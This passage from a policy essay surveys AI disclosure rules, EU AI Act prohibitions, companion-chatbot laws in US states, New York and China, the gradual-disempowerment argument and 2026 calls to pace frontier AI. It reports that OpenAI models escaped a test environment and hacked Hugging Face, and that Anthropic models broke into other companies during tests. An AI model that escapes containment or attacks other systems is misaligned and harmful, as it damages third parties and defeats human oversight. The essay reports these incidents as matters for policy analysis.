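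California's Proposition 65, passed by voters in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm. A business can be sued for leaving out a required warning, while an unnecessary one costs almost nothing, so warnings multiplied. In 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled that coffee sellers had to post one because roasting produces small amounts of acrylamide. The state exempted coffee the following year. When almost every shop has the same sign, it doesn't help shoppers choose between them. An AI provider that risks a fine for leaving out an AI notice has the same reason to put one everywhere.

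But people do heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser security warnings. Firefox users clicked past about a tenth of the warnings about malicious sites. They clicked past a third of the warnings about faulty security certificates, while Chrome users clicked past 70%, so whether people obeyed a warning depended heavily on which browser showed it. Notices can also affect the companies that have to give them. In 2008 Frito-Lay and other manufacturers settled a lawsuit under Proposition 65 by agreeing to reduce the acrylamide in their potato chips. A company might likewise keep people on its complaints line if it would otherwise have to tell callers at the start of each call that they were talking to a machine.

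None of this evidence concerns AI notices. It supports keeping them few and well designed, but not going without them.

### Rules that professions make for themselves

Scientific publishers developed a norm about AI without any legislation. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by January 2023 at least four papers and preprints listed it as an author. That month *Nature* and its sister journals said they would not accept a language model as an author, because authors must be accountable for their work, and asked researchers to document any use of one. *Science* went further and banned AI-generated text from its papers, then began allowing it with disclosure in November 2023. The ban had been too strict, and *Science* revised it within ten months, faster than most parliaments could have amended a statute.

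The editors could act quickly because researchers already expected an author to answer for a paper. Software engineers work under a similar expectation. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Yascha Mounk that AI now writes most code, but people still decide what to build, check the result and answer for it. Mounk asked whether this would last, since companies founded around AI might replace much of that human judgment. Narayanan's observations of one industry cannot settle the question.

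Some people also disclose their use of AI when nobody requires it. MINT Lab's *Yesterday in AI* (2026), a daily newsletter, names the AI models that report and edit it. Examples like this can start a norm if readers come to expect the same elsewhere. That is less likely if people who admit to using AI lose respect and so keep quiet about it.

Members of a profession know which tasks matter and can notice when a colleague cuts corners. Narayanan and Kapoor make this case for medicine, where they see little sign of doctors handing decisions to ChatGPT. But the guardrails they list are malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation. The profession writes only the codes, and the threat of malpractice suits may explain much of doctors' restraint.

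The precedents for self-restraint also come mostly from people who were not selling anything. Homeland Security News Wire cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, which did much to keep DNA research from getting ahead of scientists' understanding of its risks. It contrasts this with Boeing, which hid the 737 Max's limitations while under pressure to catch up with Airbus. A company that discloses that its chatbot is a machine may well lose customers to one that doesn't, whereas a journal editor can refuse a paper without losing readers to a laxer journal.

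### Is AI comparable to electricity?

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the writer oliviahelens agrees that benchmarks don't always measure usefulness and that organisations adopt AI slowly in safety-critical fields. She objects that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did, so the comparison with electricity understates its impact. Her objection concerns the size of the change, and a very large change can still come slowly.

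Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies an assumption that matters more for the timetable, that AI progresses through lessons only real use can teach. This is true of self-driving cars but not of AlphaZero. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by forecasters who expect superintelligence soon, developers build it in relative isolation in a laboratory. Events in 2026 fit parts of both accounts. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts claiming solutions to 377 open questions in mathematics, while Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* describes a bank customer who still had to demand a human angrily because the chatbot could not sort out a transfer. This gap is awkward for norms, because people form their expectations from the bank's chatbot, and those expectations may be badly out of date when the bank replaces it.

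Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that the dispute depends on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that better design can't remove obstacles outside an AI system, such as regulation and the time an organisation takes to change. In a footnote, though, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They also expect that if they are wrong, they will be completely wrong. According to Rodriguez, one of Anthropic's co-founders thinks AI could be improving itself with no humans involved as soon as 2027. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, includes one from August 2026 arguing that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, based on early evidence from two case studies.

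Kapoor and Narayanan made their most important concession in reply to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), in which the journalist Derek Thompson agreed that AI would affect jobs slowly but thought its dangers justified extraordinary government action. They said slow diffusion had never been their argument about misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. They rely instead on resilience, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and schools find vulnerabilities in their software. They object to restricting what AI companies may release when viable alternatives exist, partly because the burden falls on toolmakers and not on the people who do the harm. But the decades that slow diffusion allows are useful only if governments act during them, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires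 competent everyday policymaking, which the US federal government does badly.

The education writer Audrey Watters objects to calling AI "normal", which she treats as a rhetorical choice in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). Her point has some force for norms, because hearing that AI is normal may persuade people that others already accept it.

### Harms that surface late

Norms can settle through use only if people can see what goes wrong, and sometimes they can. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that pause the market. The self-driving company Cruise, which was more aggressive than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record, lost its licence and fell behind.

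Narayanan and Kapoor's own counterexample is social media. When a car crashes, investigators can usually trace the cause, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and Narayanan told Mounk that it took well over a decade for the research to arrive and for policymakers to take notice. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that some AI applications will be more like cars and others more like social media. A companion chatbot that slowly displaces a lonely user's friends is more like social media, and it can spread without any company having to reorganise itself first.

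AI developers' own accidents have also been hard to see. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it the first publicly known attack that an autonomous AI system designed and carried out. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that risks arise when AI is deployed, but these models were still being tested. One of the controls they recommend, giving a system no more access than its task needs, might have limited the damage. The visible harm did have an effect. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* quotes Altman calling it "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally". But Anthropic's models had also broken into other companies during tests, and nobody noticed for months. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes important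 limits on the EU's reporting requirement for such incidents and names two more incidents that came to light only later.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this kind of learning needs help from the law. They support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers. Disclosure to the people affected serves the same purpose, because a customer who never learns that software denied her refund can't complain about the software.

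## The case for forbidding some uses outright

Disclosing the use of AI doesn't always protect the people it affects. A man who subscribes to a companion chatbot, one designed to sustain a friendship or romance with its user, knows that he is talking to software. He may still stay up talking to it if it sends pleading messages whenever he tries to log off. A cashier whose employer announces that cameras will infer her mood smiles for them because she can't object without risking her job.

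Supporters of bans argue from such cases that disclosure protects people only if they can resist an influence once they know about it and are in a position to refuse. Recital 29 of the AI Act reflects the first condition, since it covers techniques that people may be unable to control or resist even when they are aware of them. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) add in a footnote that a chatbot or deep fake with a proper notice may still distort people's behaviour enough to break the law. The footnote establishes only that a notice is no defence, and experiments are needed to measure how often a chatbot sways people who know it is artificial.

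### Manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices, and a notice alone does not make them lawful. It took effect on 2 February 2025, eighteen months before the disclosure rules in Article 50. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €1 billion can therefore be fined up to €70 million, compared with €30 million for a missing notice. Partly because the fines are so high, the Commission wants regulators to read the bans narrowly.

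Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulation only if several conditions are all met. The AI system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must aim to materially distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and so leading them to one they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to other people. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission considers its severity, its duration and the number of people affected.

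The Commission's examples of banned uses include a companion app whose emotional cues make users dependent on it and may lead to suicidal behaviour. It says the ban does not cover a companion app whose human-like design makes users more engaged but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. Two apps could therefore look alike at release and differ only in their effects after months of use. The Commission acknowledges that psychological harm can build up unnoticed and is difficult to measure, so regulators would struggle most with the cases that worry supporters of a ban.

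The ban on manipulation can apply even if nobody intends the manipulation. For example, a system trained on people's approval can learn manipulative techniques because they earn approval. A provider does not violate the ban if the manipulative behaviour is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent significant harm.

Ordinary persuasion stays legal. Disclosure still matters here because the Commission regards influence as persuasion when people know about it, receive accurate information and can freely accept or reject it. A language app may use subliminal techniques on learners who have agreed to them, but a shop that secretly infers customers' emotions to offer them more expensive products when they are vulnerable is manipulating them.

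Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission reasons that these people are already less able to protect themselves, so a regulator does not have to show that the system impaired their ability to make an informed decision. The Commission's examples include a toy that dares a child to climb furniture in exchange for digital rewards and an algorithm that aims predatory loans at people in poor postcodes. It does not treat loneliness as such a vulnerability, because anyone can be lonely. The man with the pleading app may have subscribed because he was lonely, but he would have to rely on the ban on manipulation, which has a harder test to meet.

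### Scores, and emotions at work and school

Article 5(1)(c) bans some forms of *social scoring*, the evaluation or classification of people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. Scoring is illegal if it leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. The ban covers companies as well as public authorities. A lender that scores applicants on how they repaid earlier loans uses data from the same context. The broadband company would be using data from an unrelated context if it refused refunds to customers who scored badly because of their quarrels on a neighbourhood forum. Telling them about the score would not make the refusals legal.

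Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans software that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to Recital 44, the science behind such software is doubtful because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and employers and schools have power over their employees and pupils. Better software could resolve the scientific doubt, but the cashier would be no more able to refuse it.

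The Commission defines the workplace broadly to include shops, cars and temporary sites, according to Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines*. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* adds recruitment and probation, and gives the example of a supermarket that uses cameras to track whether its employees are happy. A call centre may still use emotion recognition software to train its staff if it keeps the results from the human resources department.

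But as Lewis Silkin points out, the ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a person's voice, face, posture or way of typing. It therefore doesn't cover an employer whose software looks for anger in the wording of an employee's emails, even if she minds that just as much. Recital 18 does not count tiredness as an emotion, so software that warns a drowsy lorry driver to rest doesn't need the safety exception.

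Where emotion recognition is legal, Article 50(3) requires deployers to notify people no later than their first exposure and to handle their data lawfully. The duty to notify does not cover systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime. A call centre may not use emotion recognition on its employees but need only notify its customers, presumably because they can hang up and go elsewhere. That assumption fails if every provider in their area uses emotion recognition.

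The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law adopted on 8 July, bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. Disclosure helps very little here, because labelling a naked picture of a real woman as fake does not spare her the humiliation.

### Companion chatbots in twelve US states

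American states have moved from requiring disclosure towards limiting what a chatbot may do. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with laws on companion chatbots at the start of September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

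The states define companion chatbots differently. Most cover chatbots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, which would include most general-purpose chatbots. Every state except Hawaii exempts bots that serve a business purpose or another narrow function, such as playing a character in a video game.

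All twelve laws require a clear notice that the user is talking to AI, and some require the provider to repeat it during long conversations. New York's 2025 law requires the notice at the start of a session and again every three hours, according to the New York Governor's Office's *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*. Washington also requires providers to stop their chatbots from claiming to be human, whatever the user's age, while several states require this only for minors.

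All twelve also require a crisis protocol for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves and referring them to a crisis service. Providers generally may not offer the chatbot in the state without one. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps for users who show such signs repeatedly, and Oregon expects providers to base these steps on clinical best practice. In New York, companies that break the 2025 law risk fines of up to $15,000 a day, which help pay for suicide prevention, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

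Ten of the twelve add duties towards minors. Providers must typically take reasonable measures to block sexual content, avoid rewards that keep children talking, prevent emotional dependence and give parents controls. In most states these duties begin when the provider knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. Colorado and Georgia also require commercially reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages, though Georgia requires them only in proportion to the risk of access to sexual content. Connecticut forbids offering a companion to minors if the provider could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. This is a heavy burden for providers of language models, because nobody can fully predict a model's output.

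Several states also prohibit providers from presenting a chatbot as a mental health professional, and Colorado extends the ban to presenting one as a dietitian or lawyer. Such a claim could mislead users even if the chatbot met every notice requirement, because a user may know that it is AI and still believe that it is licensed to treat him.

### New York's list of twelve features

New York's 2025 law was one of the two without special duties towards minors. On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, which adds them and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill, cited the death of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that his interactions with ChatGPT led to his suicide, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

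The text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), applies to any generative AI system that people address in ordinary language, by voice or in writing, and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. Despite the title, this includes general-purpose chatbots. For minors, a chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is a person or character who is human, alive or has human emotions;
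- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority;
- present anything as its personal opinion, or make emotional appeals;
- flatter the user or engage in sycophancy;
- ask about the user's emotions, or comment on them, beyond a direct response to what the user wrote;
- use anything about the user's health, well-being or personal affairs that the user confided more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session;
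- deceive minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature;
- have any other feature that simulates companionship and that the attorney general adds by regulation;
- endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or illegal or excessive drug or alcohol use;
- encourage the user to keep their conversations secret, withdraw from others, or avoid professionals and appropriate adults;
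- put keeping the user engaged ahead of its own safety guardrails;
- produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit material.

Most of these limits are based on the idea that a child can know the chatbot is AI and still grow attached to it. They often apply even when the child asks for the behaviour. If a fifteen-year-old asks what the chatbot thinks of a song, it may describe the song or report what critics thought, but it may not offer a view of its own. The chatbot also may not use anything the child has confided in the past, even when prompted.

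The January version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me". It would also have let injured people sue and, if a chatbot had encouraged a user to self-harm, presumed that the chatbot contributed to the injury unless the company showed otherwise. The legislature dropped all of these provisions but made the limit on flattery stricter, which in the January version covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety.

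Only the attorney general can enforce the final law. She can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, the company's profits from the violation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. Like California's AB 1609, the law doesn't define a violation. If each message counted as one, an evening's conversation with a child could cost a company more than a million dollars.

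A company may provide the restricted features only to users it has verified are adults, so the limits also apply to anyone whose age it has not established. Until the attorney general's rules are in force, the company must use a reasonable method that is hard to get around. It may accept a user's claim to be a minor but not a claim to be an adult. It must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires the company to keep it.

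The law exempts bots that only provide customer service, and bots that only help with efficiency, research or technical problems, provided they cannot respond on other topics. It also exempts systems that businesses use internally.

### China's rules on human-like interaction services

China's national rules on companion chatbots protect adults as well as children. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the Ministry of Public Security and three other agencies published them on 10 April 2026. They took effect on 15 July. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* describes the concerns behind them as emotional dependence, manipulation and psychological harm, particularly among minors and older adults. New York's new law, by contrast, lets adults use any companion chatbot they choose once the company has checked their age.

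The Chinese rules cover fewer products than New York's. A December 2025 draft was broader, but according to Tech Jacks Solutions, the final version applies only to services that provide sustained emotional interaction, not to customer service bots or productivity tools. Chinese regulators therefore have to decide what a service is for, which is awkward if a pupil uses one chatbot for both chemistry homework and consolation after a break-up. In New York, the limits apply to that chatbot in both conversations.

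Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services* reports that Article 14 prohibits certain services outright and that Article 19 requires providers to give users a convenient way to leave. Article 19 bears directly on the app that pleads with a man who is trying to log off. Article 12 requires user identification, whereas New York requires companies to offer a check that works without an official document or preserves anonymity. Separate measures of March 2026 require ethics committees at organisations whose AI work poses ethical risks, and expert review of some high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health, while S9051B requires no such review before release.

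Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists national security and the public interest among the rules' aims, along with the protection of individuals and the growth of the industry. The power to decide which emotional influence is harmful also lets a government decide which opinions a chatbot may encourage. This is a reason for any government that bans harmful emotional influence to define it narrowly and let courts review the definition.

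### Vague terms

Precise definitions are hard to write. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broadly worded or undefined. In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, she asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a chatbot that writes "well done" when a pupil solves an equation may be flattering her or giving accurate feedback. A company facing a $25,000 penalty for each mistake might remove the praise altogether.

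Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Meta, also argues that the vague language may violate the First Amendment (Stieber, 2026, *New York Bans Artificial Intelligence Features For Children*). The objection is stronger here than against a disclosure rule, because New York forbids particular kinds of statement, while a disclosure rule makes a chatbot identify itself but doesn't restrict what else it says. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors because it restricted protected speech. New York can argue that it is regulating the design of a product, but courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech.

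Supporters can also reply that the attorney general may clarify the terms by regulation, and that consumer law has long relied on words as broad as "deceptive". In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under such laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. The EU avoided some of the vagueness by banning manipulation only where significant harm is likely. Companies can accept that test more easily because it allows harmless flattery. But regulators then have to trace a particular harm to a particular technique, which may take years for a harm like dependence.

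California chose another approach for children in September 2026. Developers must assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. This avoids a list of forbidden phrases and can adapt as the technology changes, but parents can't tell in advance what a chatbot will refuse to do. Gluck expects that other states may copy either law.

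### Age checks for adults

To protect minors, New York makes adults prove they are adults or accept a chatbot with the restricted features switched off. Some adults will not want to send a face scan or an identity document to a company that already stores their private conversations. Deleting the data afterwards helps only if the company does so before anyone steals it.

The Supreme Court accepted a burden of this kind in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), when it allowed Texas to require age checks on pornographic websites. That case concerned material that is legally obscene for minors, which most chatbot conversations are not. Most of the twelve states instead impose duties only when a provider knows or should know that a user is a minor. This spares adults the check but rewards companies for not finding out users' ages. An adult who declines New York's check can still use a chatbot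 that answers questions, and may not mind losing the flattery.

CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, proposed applying an earlier version of the bill only to children under 13, arguing that a 16-year-old doing school research uses the internet differently from a 7-year-old playing games. Companies would still have to find out who is under 13. The change would also exclude most of the children who use companions. A Common Sense Media survey cited in El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* found that 72% of teenagers had tried one and 52% used them at least a few times a month.

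### Help that users would lose

Those figures also suggest that many teenagers value their companions. Tech:NYC warned that companies might cut minors off from tutoring tools, homework help, coding assistants and career platforms. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* made a similar objection to an earlier version of the bill, whose definition covered reading and accessibility tools that pose none of the dangers of a companion.

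The final law addresses part of this. It restricts how a chatbot behaves but still lets it explain fractions or correct an essay, and a tool that can only help with research may be exempt. But a tutoring bot that introduces itself as a pupil's maths tutor could be implying a professional relationship. A pupil who told it yesterday that she is dyslexic would also probably have to tell it again today, because it may not use what it learned about her health.

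The limit on memory could do more serious harm in a crisis. A chatbot with access to a teenager's suicidal remarks from the night before can detect that he is getting worse. Oregon requires further help for users who keep expressing such thoughts, which seems to depend on this kind of memory. New York's new law keeps the 2025 duty to detect suicidal thoughts but, read literally, stops the chatbot from using the previous night's conversation. The attorney general can interpret the two laws together in her regulations, but an exception for safety in the statute would have been clearer.

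The main objection to bans for adults is that they limit freedom. A widower may prefer a chatbot's company to an empty house, and supporters of bans have to explain why the state should overrule him. The EU and New York mostly leave the choice to him. Article 5 allows his chatbot unless it is likely to cause significant harm, and S9051B protects only minors and users whose age is unknown. It is harder to decide what to do for adults who slowly become dependent on a chatbot whose design no regulator has yet found harmful.

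Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that early rules may freeze products applies most to bans, because nobody can observe how people would have used a product the law keeps off the market. New York City has tried to get around this problem with a temporary ban. According to Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law*, in September 2026 the city barred generative AI from public school classrooms up to eighth grade for one year, with exceptions such as assistive technology, and will study the effects on children during that year. The state law has no end date and doesn't require a study.

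## The case that gradual adaptation will not keep people in control

Banning particular uses of AI and requiring its disclosure in individual encounters don't limit how much of a society's work AI does in total. The broadband company's customers each chose its chatbot freely, after being told it was AI, and still lost the telephone line. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that something similar could happen to whole economies, cultures and states, until people could no longer recover the influence they had given up.

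Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, and his co-authors describe a scenario in which people could lose control gradually, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Other warnings about AI often describe a sudden event, such as a system that deceives its developers and then seizes power.

### Why institutions serve people

People steer institutions deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting. Institutions also need people to function, and Kulveit and colleagues think this may matter more, though it is easy to overlook because every society so far has relied on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output has gone to labour for over a century. Companies try to please consumers because consumers have money, which most of them earn by working. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas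 want to earn a living, whether or not they care about her.

States have also needed their citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and mostly obey the law voluntarily. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, which limits what a ruler can do. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue, so they depend less on their citizens and have less reason to listen to them.

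Culture depends on people because ideas spread only if people adopt and repeat them. A belief that ruined every community holding it would eventually run out of believers. This is weak protection, since many cruel ideologies have flourished, but it sets some limit on the harm an idea can do.

AI could end this dependence in all three areas. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. If AI can do nearly all mental work, workers may have few other tasks to move to. Wages would then shrink as a share of the economy, governments would rely on taxes from AI profits, automated police would not refuse orders, and AI systems would write and recommend much of what people read. The argument depends most on the premise that AI can do nearly all mental work. If AI leaves people a large share of valuable work, as earlier machines did, employers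 and governments will still need them.

People would hand roles over to AI one at a time, because each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that doesn't. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, and few similar requirements apply to software. Students avoid training for jobs that AI may soon take, so fewer people can do those jobs well and the case for using AI grows. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, an essay against building artificial general intelligence (AGI), describes a chief executive whose competitors use AI advisers that make faster and better decisions. The executive adopts one too, its advice keeps proving good, and the executive's job shrinks towards clicking "yes, go ahead".

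Kulveit and colleagues think that using a healthy institution to correct a failing one can backfire. For example, if AI eliminated most wages, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the government for money to live on, and the government would no longer need their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two forms of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer and enjoy better public services but lose any real say in where the economy or the government is going. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs, which could end in extinction. The paper argues from history and economics and does not measure how far any of this has already happened.

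### What a notice for each use leaves out

Suppose that over ten years a town's broadband company starts using AI to handle complaints, its newspaper uses AI to write up council meetings, and the council uses AI to assess benefit claims. Each organisation saves money, obeys the law and posts the right notice. After those ten years, the town has no reporter who knows the councillors, no official who might speak up for a family in trouble, and fewer working taxpayers whom the council would worry about losing. Each notice covered one use of AI and was meant for one person, so none described these combined effects.

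A company could use AI instead of people to pick suppliers or decide where to invest without having to disclose it under Article 50, because the system may never interact with the public or publish anything. Yet Kulveit and colleagues list major corporate decisions among the things a society should track.

Notices disclosing AI use might even speed up the change, since a customer who sees one on every website may conclude that everyone else is content with AI. Keep The Future Human notes that students already feel pressure to use AI in assignments because many other students do.

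*Gradual Disempowerment* discloses in its acknowledgements that its six authors used Claude and ChatGPT for parts of the writing and editing. That disclosure covers only one paper, so readers still don't know what share of all papers AI now helps to write, which is the kind of figure the paper's argument depends on.

A rule requiring a human decision-maker goes further, because it reserves a role for a person. Kulveit and colleagues recommend such rules for critical decisions, along with limits on AI's autonomy and norms against insufficiently accountable AI. But they expect these measures to be mostly "stopgaps". The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, for instance by employing someone to approve whatever the software recommends. A country that keeps the rule may also fall behind one that doesn't.

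### How long adjustment takes

Another argument for slowing AI is that people and organisations need time to adjust. A degree takes three to six years, many employees stay in a job for five to ten, and voters may need an election or two to change a policy. On this reasoning, a society needs roughly five to ten years to absorb a technology on the scale of the first ChatGPT, but OpenAI released the much more capable GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT.

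Some argue that a new model brings little extra benefit while society is still reorganising around the last one, and that it adds shocks such as sudden unemployment. They conclude that capability should grow no faster than institutions can adapt. A 2023 proposal would have limited growth in the computing power used to train the largest models to 58% a year, or a doubling every eighteen months. Under that limit, developers could not have trained a model on GPT-4's scale until about 2029.

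The estimate of five to ten years is based on the length of degrees, jobs and political terms, and it may not apply to AI. Companies can also skip a generation of models, as some countries went straight to mobile phones without building landlines. A firm that adopts AI in 2026 doesn't need to master the chatbots of 2023 first. A programmer who doesn't need permission to use a better model can benefit from it immediately.

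"AI as Normal Technology" starts from the same premise, that institutions change slowly, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that this gives society time to adapt. Slow change does protect an insurer's claims staff for a while, because the insurer can't dismiss them until it has reorganised. But it doesn't protect the users of companion chatbots, because those chatbots spread without any reorganisation.

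### Calls to slow down in 2026

In late July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

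The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, worried in a comment on her signature that AI might progress far faster than societies and states can adapt. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI's Sam Altman said developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden around these new capability levels".

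The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised it for separating preparation from action, which let people who disagreed about the danger sign it. Some signed with open doubts. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but would rather have a plan than panic. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, also point out that AI may produce cures for diseases, which a slowdown would delay. They favour preparing the means to slow down and choosing policies that would do little damage if the danger proves overblown.

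In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress as well as preparation, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and the Hugging Face attack showed what a more capable swarm of agents might do. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk and would give society time to deliberate about how AI is used.

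Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused a slowdown and the Chinese side dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", though the two countries did take steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk supported Amodei but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would spare people some shocks but give them little chance to adjust.

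Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic let six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, work inside the company from mid-October. This first outside look, two months after the call to slow down, found that development had sped up. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to AI itself.

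Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November and again rejected a full pause. The law would require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on using AI to build its successors, and a block on models whose capabilities outgrow their safeguards. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the limit on using AI would bar a developer from using a much more capable new model to advance the next one for an initial 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the limit and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

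Some critics thought Amodei's plan did too little, and others distrusted its source. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill in September to ban AI that surpasses human intellect. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who judges Anthropic by its lobbying and says the only federal bill it had supported would have done none of what Amodei described. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under a plan from the company that is winning the race.

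This debate also affects state rules on chatbots. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees about the most advanced models but is open to federal law overriding states on content labelling, deepfakes and child safety. A deal like that could slow development of the most advanced models but also override laws like New York's.

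These delays are much shorter than the five years in the adjustment argument. Six weeks is about 2% of that time, and even Amodei's extra year or two is less than half of it. The time would also go mainly to making AI systems reliable and secure. Kulveit and colleagues consider that insufficient because people can lose their roles to systems that work perfectly.

### Warnings, practice and habit

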